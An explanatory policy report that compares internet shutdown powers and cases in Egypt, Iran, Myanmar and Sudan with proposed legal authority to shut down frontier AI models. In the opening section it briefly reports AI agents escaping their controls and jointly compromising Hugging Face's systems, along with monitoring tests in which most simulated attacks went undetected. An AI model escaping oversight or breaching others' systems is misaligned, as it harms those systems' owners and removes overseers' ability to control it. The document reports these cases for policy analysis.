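# Internet Shutdowns and Kill-Switch Powers as Precedent for AI Shutdown Authority

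## Internet shutdowns and the question they raise about AI

Governments have shut down communications networks many hundreds of times, from Egypt in 2011 to Iran in 2026. In June 2026, a US government order led to AI models being taken offline as well. Citing national security, the United States sent the AI company Anthropic an export-control order about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had disabled both for every customer in the world. Anthropic made this public in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official then confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

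Some members of Congress want to turn that improvised act into a standing legal power. Governments have hardly ever ordered anyone to stop an AI model, so there is very little experience by which to judge such a power. But they have ordered telephone and internet companies to stop service for at least fifteen years, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and researchers have recorded who gave the orders, on what grounds, and how long the shutdowns lasted. It is unclear how much of that record applies to AI.

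### What counts as a shutdown

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or phone service that those in power order or impose on a place, a population or a type of service. The usual test comes from KeepItOn, a coalition that campaigns against shutdowns, and appears in the *#KeepItOn Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project*, a database that the digital rights group Access Now keeps for the coalition. The disruption must be intentional and must leave communications "inaccessible or effectively unusable" for a specific population or location. Storms and accidental cable breaks therefore don't count. But intent can be hard to prove. During protests in Kenya in 2024, internet providers blamed undersea cables for an outage that Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) treats as a likely shutdown.

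The least targeted form of shutdown is a nationwide blackout. Tanzania's began on election day in October 2025 and lasted five days and six hours, according to *Internet Shutdowns*, a tracker run by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet. More often, authorities cut access in a region, a district or a single town. In December 2025, officials in the Indian state of Odisha suspended mobile and fixed-line internet across the Malkangiri district for almost a week. Authorities can also stop mobile data but leave fixed lines running, which fully cuts off anyone who goes online only by phone. This happened in the Baksa district of Assam, where mobile internet stayed off for 44 days from October 2025.

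Throttling means slowing a service until it is barely usable, without cutting it off. Russia throttled Twitter (now X) after invading Ukraine in February 2022, then blocked it completely on 4 March. A platform block cuts off one service, typically a social network or messaging app, and leaves the rest of the internet working. Access Now counts such blocks as shutdowns because billions of people use the internet mainly through these platforms. It classes blocks on news sites as censorship instead, because those sites publish to readers rather than let people message each other.

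How long a shutdown lasts depends a good deal on its form. Of the national shutdowns that the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, a Venezuelan internet-freedom group, reviewed for 2019 to 2025, 83.1% ended within a day. Platform blocks still in force had a median age of more than 900 days. The two groups also found that regional cuts outlast national ones, which they attribute to a smaller cut doing the government less practical, economic and reputational damage. If they are right, narrowing a shutdown spares most people but also makes it easier to keep in place.

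### How many there are

Access Now and the KeepItOn coalition documented 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record. The totals were 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023, according to Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*. Myanmar (95), India (65) and Pakistan (20) accounted for more than half of the 2025 shutdowns, according to Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising repression meets global resistance*. Armed conflict set off 125 of the 313 and protests another 64.

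The Internet Society counts far fewer shutdowns than KeepItOn, although it belongs to that coalition and uses the same definition. In early 2026 its tracker showed 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports 916 events over those seven years, about as many as KeepItOn recorded from 2023 to 2025 alone.

Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a platform block only if it is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten most used web services, and it excludes outages caused by malicious activity. Access Now includes blocks on smaller platforms such as Signal and Grindr, and counts a continuing block again in every year it lasts. It also includes disruptions that armies cause through airstrikes, cyberattacks or fuel embargoes. Conflict is behind 40%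 of KeepItOn's cases, so how each organisation treats wartime damage probably matters a lot.

The two organisations also set different thresholds and require different evidence. Access Now records any disruption longer than an hour, even in a single neighbourhood, if it can attribute it to a specific cause. It accepts first-hand accounts, news reports and official orders as well as traffic measurements. The Internet Society requires a significant group of people to have lost access, and its staff usually start from a visible drop in traffic and then look for reports that explain it. In a July release note, the Internet Society (2026) acknowledged that it generally asks for more specific technical data than some of its partners, and so had left out events that looked like shutdowns. It has since added an "unconfirmed" category for them.

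Measurement does miss many shutdowns, as independent work from the Georgia Institute of Technology supports. In *Gaps in the Record*, Cheek, Bischof and colleagues (2026) compared KeepItOn's database with the event list of IODA, a project at their own institute that monitors losses of connectivity and supplies data to the Internet Society. IODA's list contained only 33.9% of KeepItOn's events for 2024, up from 13.3% for 2021. They then examined 73 nationwide shutdowns since 2022 that were missing from the list. In some cases, the signals had dropped but nobody had recorded the event. Other shutdowns barely showed in the signals. In Ukraine in November 2024, after attacks on the power system, one signal fell from 100% to about 90%, too little to trigger an alert. In Senegal in July 2023, traffic on two networks fell almost to zero, but the country's largest network kept running, so national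 figures barely changed. In Sudan in June 2022, web traffic collapsed for about two hours a day, but the signals that show whether networks are connected stayed flat.

However, the Internet Society's count is not simply a stricter subset of KeepItOn's. Some governments cut the internet during school exams to stop cheating, and Access Now counts a whole season of these cuts as one shutdown if they follow from one decision. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre logged 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, most notably in Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria. KeepItOn counted 11 shutdowns of any kind in Algeria, Iraq and Syria that year, most likely because it combines cuts that the Internet Society logs separately.

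The KeepItOn and Internet Society counts are both best read as minimums, and neither ranks countries reliably. Access Now attributes 20 shutdowns in 2025 to Russian authorities, but it is still verifying emerging information that suggests hundreds or thousands of disruptions across the country. India ranks high partly because its courts require the authorities to publish their shutdown orders, which makes Indian shutdowns unusually easy to document. The lists also disagree on whether the United States had a shutdown in 2025. KeepItOn lists one, while the Internet Society lists none for North America in seven years.

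### Who stands between the user and the service

Phones and home lines reach the internet through operators, the companies that run telephone and internet networks and carry customers' traffic to and from other networks. A customer can bypass an operator only by using another one or a satellite. A government can therefore cut off millions of people without touching their devices by ordering a handful of companies to stop carrying traffic. The result depends on how each company complies. In Russia, every provider carries out blocking orders on its own equipment, and what users can reach varies from one network to the next. Authorities have also begun to target satellite service, which bypasses local operators. KeepItOn recorded 14 shutdowns of low-orbit satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before.

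People reach a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, in a similar way. The model consists of its weights, billions of numbers fixed by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so the developers of the leading closed models keep the weights to themselves, on their own machines or a cloud company's. A user's request travels over the internet to those machines, which run the model (a step known as inference) and send back only the answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's own website and tools, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as the ways to reach the model.

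A developer is in roughly the same position as a network operator. If it stops inference, users everywhere lose the model at once. It can also block one account or slow the service down, much as an operator can cut off one district or throttle one app. However, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to unplug. The comparison also fails for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Once other people have copies, no company controls their access to the model, so there is no intermediary to receive a shutdown order.

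### Capability and authority

Shutdown capability is the technical ability to stop a network or a model. Shutdown authority is the legal power to order that someone stop it. The phrase "kill switch" is used for both, which causes much confusion. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji use it for a capability, a system that lets an organisation quickly stop a process it believes is contributing to harm, like those already in refineries and chemical plants. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* uses it for authority when it asks whether Washington now has a kill switch for American AI labs. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers the two in separate subsections. One requires large AI companies to maintain the means of stopping a model, and the other lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order the use of those means.

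The legal authority to order a shutdown and the practical ability to carry it out can exist separately. Anthropic could already switch off its own models when a government asserted the power, in June, to make it do so. Rozenshtein finds the body of law behind that claim a plausible basis for it, but not clearly applicable to remote use of a model. A government could also issue an order that nobody can carry out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if US officials tried to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. Officials might not find the right building, and even if they did, on-site backup power might keep the system running, as it kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

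A shutdown can also affect more people than the order covers if the operator lacks precise controls. The June directive concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time, so Americans lost the models too. When an operator can switch off a single district, officials can order a small shutdown. Without that kind of control, the only choice is to cut off everyone or no one.

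Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an off-switch to Canadian MPs as having the "technical, institutional and legal capability" to restrict AI if the political will exists, according to testimony published on openparliament.ca. The institutional part is easy to overlook, but somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do, and know whom to call.

### The case for fearing the power, and for fearing its absence

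Opponents of an AI shutdown power can point to how officials have used their existing power over networks. In 2025 KeepItOn found 70 shutdowns, in 21 countries, that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses in the same place and period. The overlap doesn't prove that officials cut the network to hide the abuse, but a blackout makes abuse harder to report whatever its purpose. With AI, opponents fear arbitrary or political use more than hidden killings. Rozenshtein describes the June letter as standardless and based on contested facts, and it went to a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The R Street Institute objects that all software has flaws, so a power that any newly found flaw can trigger could be used against any lab at any time. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown,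 what the order would do and when it would be justified.

Supporters of AI shutdown authority point to an incident earlier in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without legal authority, stopping a system like that depends on the company noticing and being willing to act. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests of its automated monitoring, 20 of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight every time. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Lieu's office, Lieu called it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the federal government have clear authority to use it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that today neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an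 escaped system.

Many people hold both fears. In its statement objecting to the June order, Anthropic also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that Washington has no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem, only the blunt tools of emergency export controls and private pressure. Not every government accepts that it lacks adequate powers. In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

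## How a government cuts off a network

Egypt's blackout of January 2011 is unusually well documented because public archives recorded the country's internet routes disappearing, and a court later examined who had given the orders.

### Egypt, 27 January to 2 February 2011

The Egyptian government had practised before it cut communications in January 2011. In April 2008, during a strike by textile workers, it set up an "emergency room", a committee of ministries, security agencies and phone companies that met at the Ramses telephone exchange in Cairo. In October 2010 it tested cutting mobile service in a single city or governorate (province) and blocking or slowing chosen websites. These details come from *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution* (Ramadan, 2018), a report for the Egyptian rights group AFTE that draws on the court case and leaked security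 documents.

On 20 January 2011, with protests called for the 25th, Prime Minister Ahmed Nazif met ministers and security chiefs. The interior minister, Habib al-Adly, later testified that he told them he saw a need to cut communications, and that nobody objected. The ministers reopened the emergency room and staffed it around the clock. Hatem Dweidar, the head of Vodafone Egypt, recounted in Egypt Independent's *Vodafone "given orders to suspend service 2 days before 25 January protests"* that security officials summoned the mobile companies on 23 January and told them the situation required a suspension of service.

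The companies had little legal ground to refuse. Article 67 of Egypt's 2003 telecommunications law let the state take over any operator's network and staff in a natural disaster, a military mobilisation or any other situation related to national security. The law defined national security as the affairs of the presidency, the armed forces, the interior ministry and several other bodies, so officials did not have to show a specific danger. Anyone who disobeyed risked prison under Article 82, and the courts would suspend the operator's licence until it complied. Dweidar said the law also let the authorities cut service themselves if a company refused. Ramadan argues that the shutdown nevertheless broke the constitution, which allowed interference with private communications only by court order and for a limited time.

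The first cut, on 25 January, covered only the area around Tahrir Square, where protesters were gathering. Vodafone checked that its two competitors, Mobinil and Etisalat, had received the same order, and then switched off its service. The government also blocked Twitter that day. On 27 January al-Adly told the emergency room several times to extend the shutdown. He wanted the internet cut nationwide from that night, and mobile service cut in Cairo, Alexandria and some other areas for a day from Friday morning.

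Providers took Egypt off the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), the system that normally keeps it reachable. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and each uses BGP to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass the announcement on until routers all over the world have a path. If a network withdraws its announcements, those routers delete the path and have nowhere to send the traffic, though the cables and machines may all still work. Some Egyptian computers could even send data out during the blackout, but replies could not reach them.

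At 10 p.m. on 27 January, Cairo time, the rest of the world could see 2,928 Egyptian prefixes. Small batches vanished over the next two hours. The main wave began at 12:12 a.m., and about 2,500 prefixes disappeared within 20 minutes. By 1:30 a.m. only 176, or 6%, were left, according to *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013), which used public routing archives.

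State-controlled Telecom Egypt disconnected first, at 12:12, followed by Raya at 12:13, Link Egypt at 12:17, Etisalat Misr at 12:19 and Internet Egypt at 12:25. These times come from a timeline by the monitoring company Renesys, which Bollow (2011) copied into a mailing-list post, *Urgent*. Scientific American inferred from the gaps of about three minutes that somebody was phoning the providers one by one. That is plausible, since Dweidar said the next day's orders about mobile service came by phone. But Dainotti and colleagues caution that the sequence in which routes vanish does not reliably show the sequence of decisions.

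One provider, Noor, kept all 83 of its prefixes. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange and two large banks. In *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, written at the time, Cowie (2011) wondered whether the government had spared Noor so that the markets could open. Ramadan supports that explanation, reporting that the government moved stock-exchange traffic and some other economic operations to Noor. Activists also used a Noor connection in a flat near Tahrir Square to send out news of the protests. Late on 31 January, Noor's routes disappeared as well, almost all at the same moment.

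Vodafone restored voice calls on Saturday 29 January. The company said, in a statement carried in Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011), that the authorities could have closed its network themselves and that service would then have taken much longer to restore. Internet service stayed off until 2 February, when the General Intelligence agency told the emergency room to restore it. The first routes reappeared at 11:29 a.m., and more than 2,500 were back by 11:56. Text messaging did not return until 6 February. The protests had continued throughout, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

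In May 2011 an administrative court ordered Mubarak, Nazif and al-Adly to pay 540 million Egyptian pounds to the treasury for the damage to the economy. Al-Adly owed the largest share, 300 million. The judges found that the three had used national security as a pretext for protecting the regime. They considered the shutdown illegal but cleared the phone and internet companies because the companies had acted out of fear of losing their licences or facing criminal penalties.

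The Supreme Administrative Court annulled the award in March 2018. It held that the blackout was lawful and served the public interest, relying on testimony from security officers and an earlier criminal court finding that the decision was correct, according to Egypt Independent's *Supreme Court clears Mubarak, Adly, Nazif over communications blackout during 2011 revolt*. By then each of the officials had blamed others. Mubarak disowned the decision, and al-Adly said he had not known that the power was his. After seven years of litigation, neither the officials who ordered the blackout nor the companies that carried it out were held liable for it.

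### Other ways to cut service

Withdrawing routes is quick, but it takes down whole networks and the entire world can see it happen. Governments have several alternatives.

| Method | How precise it is | Who has to cooperate | How outsiders detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Whole networks or blocks of addresses | Each network, or the gateway that connects them to the world | Public routing records change within minutes |
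| Discarding traffic at a gateway | Anything from one service to a whole country | Whoever runs the gateway | Devices stop answering, though their routes are still up |
| Cutting mobile data | A province, a town or the area around a square, at chosen hours | Mobile operators | Large cuts show in measurements; small ones often surface only through users' reports |
| Throttling | One service, or all traffic | Internet providers or the gateway | Speed tests and falling traffic |
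| Blocking names or platforms | One website or app | Every provider, or the gateway | Tests run inside the country |
| Cutting power or cables | Everyone who depends on the damaged site | Nobody, if the attacker can reach it | Connections drop, but the cause can look accidental |

Within weeks of Egypt's blackout, Libya moved from withdrawing routes to packet filtering, in which routers discard traffic that matches a rule. On the night of 18 February 2011, its state operator withdrew the routes to all 12 of its prefixes, out of 13 assigned to the country. It did so again the next night, but the routes came back after about an hour while traffic did not resume until morning. Dainotti and colleagues concluded that the operator had probably used that hour to set up filtering. In March, Libya cut the internet for nearly four days by filtering alone. Filtering is harder to detect from abroad and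 lets the operator exempt chosen users. A small amount of traffic from a few Libyan networks continued during the March shutdown.

Cutting mobile data is often the easiest way to target a place. In Egypt, the government cut it off in one square by calling three companies. During the 2022 protests, Iran chose when to cut service as well as where, switching off mobile networks every night for about two weeks. The shutdowns totaled roughly 100 hours, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), while fixed lines kept running, which limited the economic damage.

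Platform blocks are more selective still. A provider can tamper with its name servers, the computers that translate a website's name into a numeric address, so that the user's device gets a false answer or none. It can also inspect traffic and drop whatever is going to a particular service. Nepal singled out 26 social media and messaging platforms for suspension in September 2025, according to UN Geneva's *UN warns of rising internet shutdowns as digital blackouts spread worldwide* (2026). People can use the rest of the internet to get around such blocks. In 2011, Egyptians who expected only a social media ban had already begun sharing software to get around it.

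A government can destroy equipment or cut its power without an operator's cooperation, but somebody has to reach machines that may be spread over a wide area. Armies can reach them from a distance. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 18 of the shutdowns in 2025 to perpetrators outside the affected territory. Even an ordinary cut can affect a neighboring country, as when Cameroon's 2025 shutdown disrupted service in the Central African Republic.

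### How outsiders measure a shutdown

Officials often don't admit to a shutdown. In 2025 they publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns that coincided with protests. Researchers therefore look for evidence they can collect from abroad, and IODA combines three kinds.

It checks public routing records every five minutes for withdrawn routes. It also sends short test messages to devices on about 4.2 million blocks of addresses at least once every ten minutes and counts how many reply. The third signal comes from a "network telescope", a range of unused addresses that receives only stray traffic, much of it from infected computers looking for others to infect. If a country's share of this traffic suddenly drops, its computers have probably lost their connection. In 2011 the stray traffic from Egypt collapsed at almost the same moment as the country's routes were withdrawn.

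Relying on one signal to measure a shutdown can be misleading. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80–88% of Iran's address blocks remained announced during its shutdowns of 2022 and 2026. That is about the normal level, because Iran keeps 12–20% of its blocks off the global internet at all times. Anyone who watched only the routes would have missed the blackout. After service returned, a commercial scan of the internet showed 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before, but most of the roughly three million extra devices did not exist. Equipment at Iran's international gateway was generating the replies.

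These signals all measure a country's connection to the outside world. They show little about whether people can still reach domestic websites, or whether one app has stopped working. Somebody has to run tests inside the country to find that out, and IODA warns that the Iranian authorities would regard such tests as sedition.

### Why a few companies are enough

Fifty-one networks managed Egypt's internet addresses, but six dominated, and most of the country's other users depended on them directly or indirectly. Most, if not all, of the undersea cable circuits led to the Ramses exchange, the main hub of the state-controlled telephone company and the building where the emergency room met. Dainotti and colleagues argue that the network was easy to manipulate because few companies had international connections and the state controlled the physical links. Libya's network was even easier to manipulate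 because its two undersea cables both landed in Tripoli and one state-owned operator ran nearly all of it.

A shutdown therefore requires that a few companies carry most of the traffic and that the government has power over each of them. Foreign ownership gave little protection. Vodafone's parent company was British, but its licence, engineers and masts were in Egypt, and Dweidar later said that armed men had raided its offices. Ramy Raouf, an Egyptian digital rights researcher, believes the companies could have refused, and points to Noor. Noor is weak evidence for that because the government apparently wanted it to stay up. Raouf's interviews with 11 telecoms employees are stronger evidence against the companies. The employees described internal warnings and technical preparations from 18 January onwards, which makes it hard to believe that the orders took anyone by surprise.

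A shutdown can miss connections that bypass the companies on the list. A few prefixes of Egypt's largest provider remained reachable through foreign carriers. In Libya, a satellite company based abroad never withdrew its routes, but its Libyan customers lost service anyway. Dainotti and colleagues suspect that the government jammed the signal.

### Iran's domestic network and tiered access

Cutting a country off from the world usually breaks much of its domestic internet too. After Egypt's blackout, New York Times reporters Glanz and Markoff attributed the domestic disruption to the country's dependence on servers abroad. HuffPost's *Data Casts Doubt on Glanz and Markoff's Egypt Kill Switch Theory* disputes their account, and Egypt Independent reported that officials had also asked providers to disable the local network. The domestic disruption made the blackout expensive to continue, whether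 or not the government intended it.

Iran has spent years building a way around that problem, the National Information Network, which keeps domestic websites and services running without a link to the global internet. International traffic passes mainly through the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, the state's central gateway. The government can order that company to discard foreign traffic, and banks, ministries and other domestic services can in principle carry on.

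Iran's shutdown system was still crude in November 2019. Iran withdrew many of its routes, and the share of its address blocks visible to the rest of the world fell from 85.1% to as low as 54.7%. Providers disconnected at noticeably different times, and most people could still use the domestic network during the five-day blackout. By June 2025, during the war with Israel, the authorities had stopped relying on route withdrawal. They instead discarded traffic and used whitelisting, which blocks everything except approved users or services.

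Even so, the method partly failed when they used it in a hurry. On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, the state gateway began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) shows that most routes for IPv4, the older and far more widely used system, stayed up while traffic collapsed. Only about 3% of the usual devices responded to IODA's tests. The domestic network also went down, as did the privileged SIM cards that had worked in June. The authorities began restoring approved services on 18 January, a week before wider access started to return.

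The next shutdown lasted far longer. It began as the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, became almost total on 1 March and ended on 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka put its length at 86 days, the longest on record for Iran, while Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, counts 88. Separately managed networks collapsed almost simultaneously, which fits a single cut at the gateway much better than a series of calls to providers. This time the public got some domestic service back, including a limited version of Google Search.

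On 14 April, with most people still cut off from the global internet, the government introduced "Internet Pro". According to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), it gave state bodies and authorised businesses unfiltered global access while everyone else stayed on the domestic network. IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, reports that registered freelancers and academics were also eligible. It found that the networks still online, such as state infrastructure and universities, largely matched the groups the scheme favoured.

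That match is suggestive, but a network can stay online for other reasons. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that some networks that appeared to stay online, including part of the cloud company ArvanCloud, connected through foreign carriers and had never been behind the state gateway. The networks that stayed reachable behind it were mostly infrastructure, such as the core of the mobile system and the state's own backbone. The government's announcement and small rises in traffic at a participating mobile operator are stronger evidence for tiered access.

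General access returned in one centrally coordinated step, with no visible change in the routes. Users cited in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) said that a month later connections were slower than before the war, and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even through virtual private networks, which disguise where traffic is going.

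## Network shutdowns during the coups in Myanmar and Sudan

Established governments ordered the shutdowns in Egypt and Iran, but the orders in Myanmar in 2021 and in Sudan in 2019 and 2021 came from generals who had just overthrown a government and faced mass protests. The generals had no lawful claim to office, and therefore no lawful authority over the network, but the operators obeyed them anyway.

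### Myanmar, from wire cutters to nightly blackouts

Before dawn on 1 February 2021, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters entered data centres in Yangon and other cities and ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. They also cut wires without knowing what the wires did, according to The Japan Times (2021). Reuters' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021) cites a source who said that staff at one data centre resisted and that soldiers smashed monitors to threaten them.

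The shutdown in Myanmar was patchy. Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar*, found that the number of the country's address blocks visible to the rest of the world fell by 46%, from 695 to 376. The foreign-owned operators Telenor (Norway) and Ooredoo (Qatar) began losing service at about 3:30 a.m. MPT, which is state-backed, and Mytel, which the army partly owns, followed about three hours later. Two other providers had no significant outage. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that Myanmar probably had no nationwide kill switch, and that each provider received its orders, or acted on them, at a different time.

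Service returned that afternoon, but over the next two months the junta blocked one means of access after another. *Unplugged in Myanmar* (2021), a briefing by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, describes the sequence. On 3 February the communications ministry ordered providers to block Facebook, the main way many people in Myanmar found information online. It added Twitter and Instagram on 5 February. The next day, as protests grew, it ordered mobile operators to shut off data, and most networks went down for about 28 hours. Starting on 15 February, the internet was off from 1 a.m. until about 9 a.m. for 72 nights in a row.

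On 15 March, mobile data stayed off after the nightly cut. The military extended the ban to public Wi-Fi on 17 March and, on 1 April, to the fixed wireless connections that most households with home internet used. After that, only people with a physical line could get online. The country had about 600,000 fibre connections and 54 million people. The nightly cuts ended on 28 April. In May the ministry sent providers a list of permitted apps and websites. The list included Tinder but not Facebook or Twitter, and providers applied it unevenly.

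The nightly cuts began and ended at the same time on most networks, unlike the cut on the day of the coup. Padmanabhan and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that the new regime was consolidating its control over the providers. Staffing changes support this interpretation. The military had put officers from its Signal Corps in charge of the telecommunications department, according to two people cited in *A digital firewall in Myanmar, built with guns and wire cutters*, a New York Times report from that month. Seizing the buildings gave the army a few hours of partial blackout, but it took about two weeks to impose blackouts on a fixed schedule.

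### The powers the junta inherited

The ministry's February orders relied on the Telecommunications Law of 2013. Section 77 allows the ministry, "when an emergency situation arises to operate for public interest", to direct a licensed operator to suspend service, intercept communications or hand over information. It also allows the ministry to take temporary control of the operator's service and equipment. Telenor's *Authority Request Legal Overview* (2017) noted that the ministry needed the government's approval, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the section. ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar* (2017) recommended deleting the section, banning internet cuts completely, and requiring any other emergency restriction to be narrowly defined and approved in advance by a judge.

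Section 77 stayed in force, and the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi used it. In June 2019 the ministry ordered operators to shut off mobile internet in nine townships of Rakhine and Chin States, where the army was fighting an ethnic armed group, the Arakan Army. The shutdown lasted 19 months, with some interruptions. Aid groups and local politicians reported that many people there had not heard of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the ministry used the same section to order 2,147 websites blocked, partly on the grounds that they spread false news about the virus. Several belonged to ethnic news outlets that had often reported on the army's conduct and had not covered the pandemic.

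The elected government also left the junta the beginnings of a surveillance system. In late 2020 the ministry pressed operators to install equipment that would let the authorities listen to calls and read messages without the companies' help. Reuters reports that former military officers made the decisions at the ministry, and that executives understood the army would have control. Reuters could not establish how involved senior civilians were.

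When the generals took over, they therefore had a ministry that knew how to issue shutdown orders, operators that had carried them out, and a law that both could cite. On 3 February the ministry ended the shutdown in Rakhine and Chin and ordered the block on Facebook. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Military Blocks Internet During Coup* (2021) pointed out that the techniques used on the day of the coup were ones the government had already used in those two states.

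Myanmar's telecommunications law probably mattered most in the first weeks after the coup. Soldiers could cut cables by force, but nightly shutdowns required engineers at many companies to follow instructions, and section 77 gave those companies a reason to comply. Telenor's *Directive to block social media services Twitter and Instagram in Myanmar* (2021) accepted that the order had a legal basis but disputed that it was necessary or proportionate. The law seems to have mattered less as the junta tightened its control. At least one provider received the 1 April order against fixed wireless by email, with no reason or legal basis given. A narrower law would probably not have stopped the generals, but it would have made their first orders harder to present as routine.

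Competition among internet providers didn't prevent Myanmar's 2021 shutdowns. When the previous military government cut the internet in 2007, the country had only two providers, both state-controlled. By 2021 it had about a dozen, as well as four mobile operators, two of them foreign-owned. Padmanabhan and colleagues had thought this variety might hinder a national shutdown, and were surprised by how effective the military's censorship was.

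### Telenor and the limits of refusal

Telenor had 18 million customers and 734 employees in Myanmar, and it was the only operator that told the public about the orders it received. Telenor's *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022* lists 12 entries for the first two weeks, each with a date and a status. Eleven concern cuts or blocks, and one is the order restoring service in Rakhine and Chin. The entry for 1 February reads "Forced nationwide network shutdown".

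Telenor objected to some of the orders but complied with them, citing local law and the safety of its staff. Four sources told Reuters that Telenor and Ooredoo executives who protested were warned to keep quiet or lose their licences. Another industry source said refusing seemed pointless because "they can just come in with guns and cut the wires". On 14 February Telenor stopped publishing the orders, after learning that further disclosures could seriously endanger its employees. The nightly blackouts began a few hours later, so Telenor's published list does not include them.

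In a submission to Norway's contact point for complaints about multinational companies, Telenor (2024) said that the junta had forced it out of the country by ordering it to activate the interception equipment. Obeying would have breached Norwegian and EU sanctions and put users at severe risk. The company considered handing back its licence, selling the business, or abruptly switching off its network, which would itself have cut off millions of people. In mediation, Telenor and its critics agreed that every option carried severe human rights risks.

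In July 2021, Telenor announced a deal to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group of Lebanon for $105 million. The junta held up the deal until M1 took on a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu. According to Deccan Herald's *Telenor says sale of Myanmar unit gets final approval from junta*, Shwe Byain Phyu was to own 80% of the business, and its chairman had a history of business ties to the military. The company denies links to the army. The sale closed on 25 March 2022. Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada (2022) had warned that the military was bringing all network services under its control and that Telenor's customers were in danger. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, had already complained to the contact point on behalf of 474 civil society groups. Telenor says the mediation could not begin until the sale had closed and its staff were free to leave Myanmar.

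In September 2026, Norwegian police named Telenor as a formal suspect in complicity in crimes against humanity and in sanctions breaches, according to NTB's *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*. The case concerns customer data, not the shutdowns, and suspect status is a step short of an indictment. The Norwegian state owns 54% of the company. The same week, a Norwegian court allowed a class action over the records of at least 1,253 customers to proceed. The claimants link the disclosures to the execution of one prominent dissident and the imprisonment of another, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor denies liability. A spokesman said its staff risked "prison, torture or the death penalty" if they disobeyed, according to B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026).

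Egypt's administrative court accepted a milder version of that defence in 2011, when it cleared the phone companies because they had feared for their licences. Staff in Myanmar faced much greater danger. But if such a threat excuses a company, nobody outside the regime is answerable for what the company does under it. Telenor's strongest critics would say it should have planned for this before it had millions of customers' records to protect.

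### Sudan's generals and the courts

Sudan's military council took power after the fall of long-time president Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. On 3 June, security forces attacked a sit-in outside army headquarters in Khartoum and killed more than 100 people, and the council cut off the internet for 37 days. A 2018 law let the regulator disrupt any communications that broke the law but gave little further detail, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Internet shutdown in Sudan*.

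A Khartoum lawyer, Abdelazim al-Hassan, sued his mobile operator, Zain, instead of the generals. He argued that the shutdown broke the company's contract with him and stopped him from working, according to ReliefWeb. On 23 June the court ordered Zain to reconnect him. Zain did, but only for his own SIM card, because he had sued in a personal capacity. Al-Hassan told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that he was the only civilian in Sudan who could get online without complicated workarounds. He went back to court for other customers. On 9 July the court issued a broader ruling, and mobile data returned the next day. In September the court ordered two other operators, Sudani and MTN, to print apologies on the front pages of Khartoum's newspapers, according to Global Voices.

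Zain's narrow compliance showed that it could reconnect a single customer during a national shutdown and gave al-Hassan a legal route he could use again.

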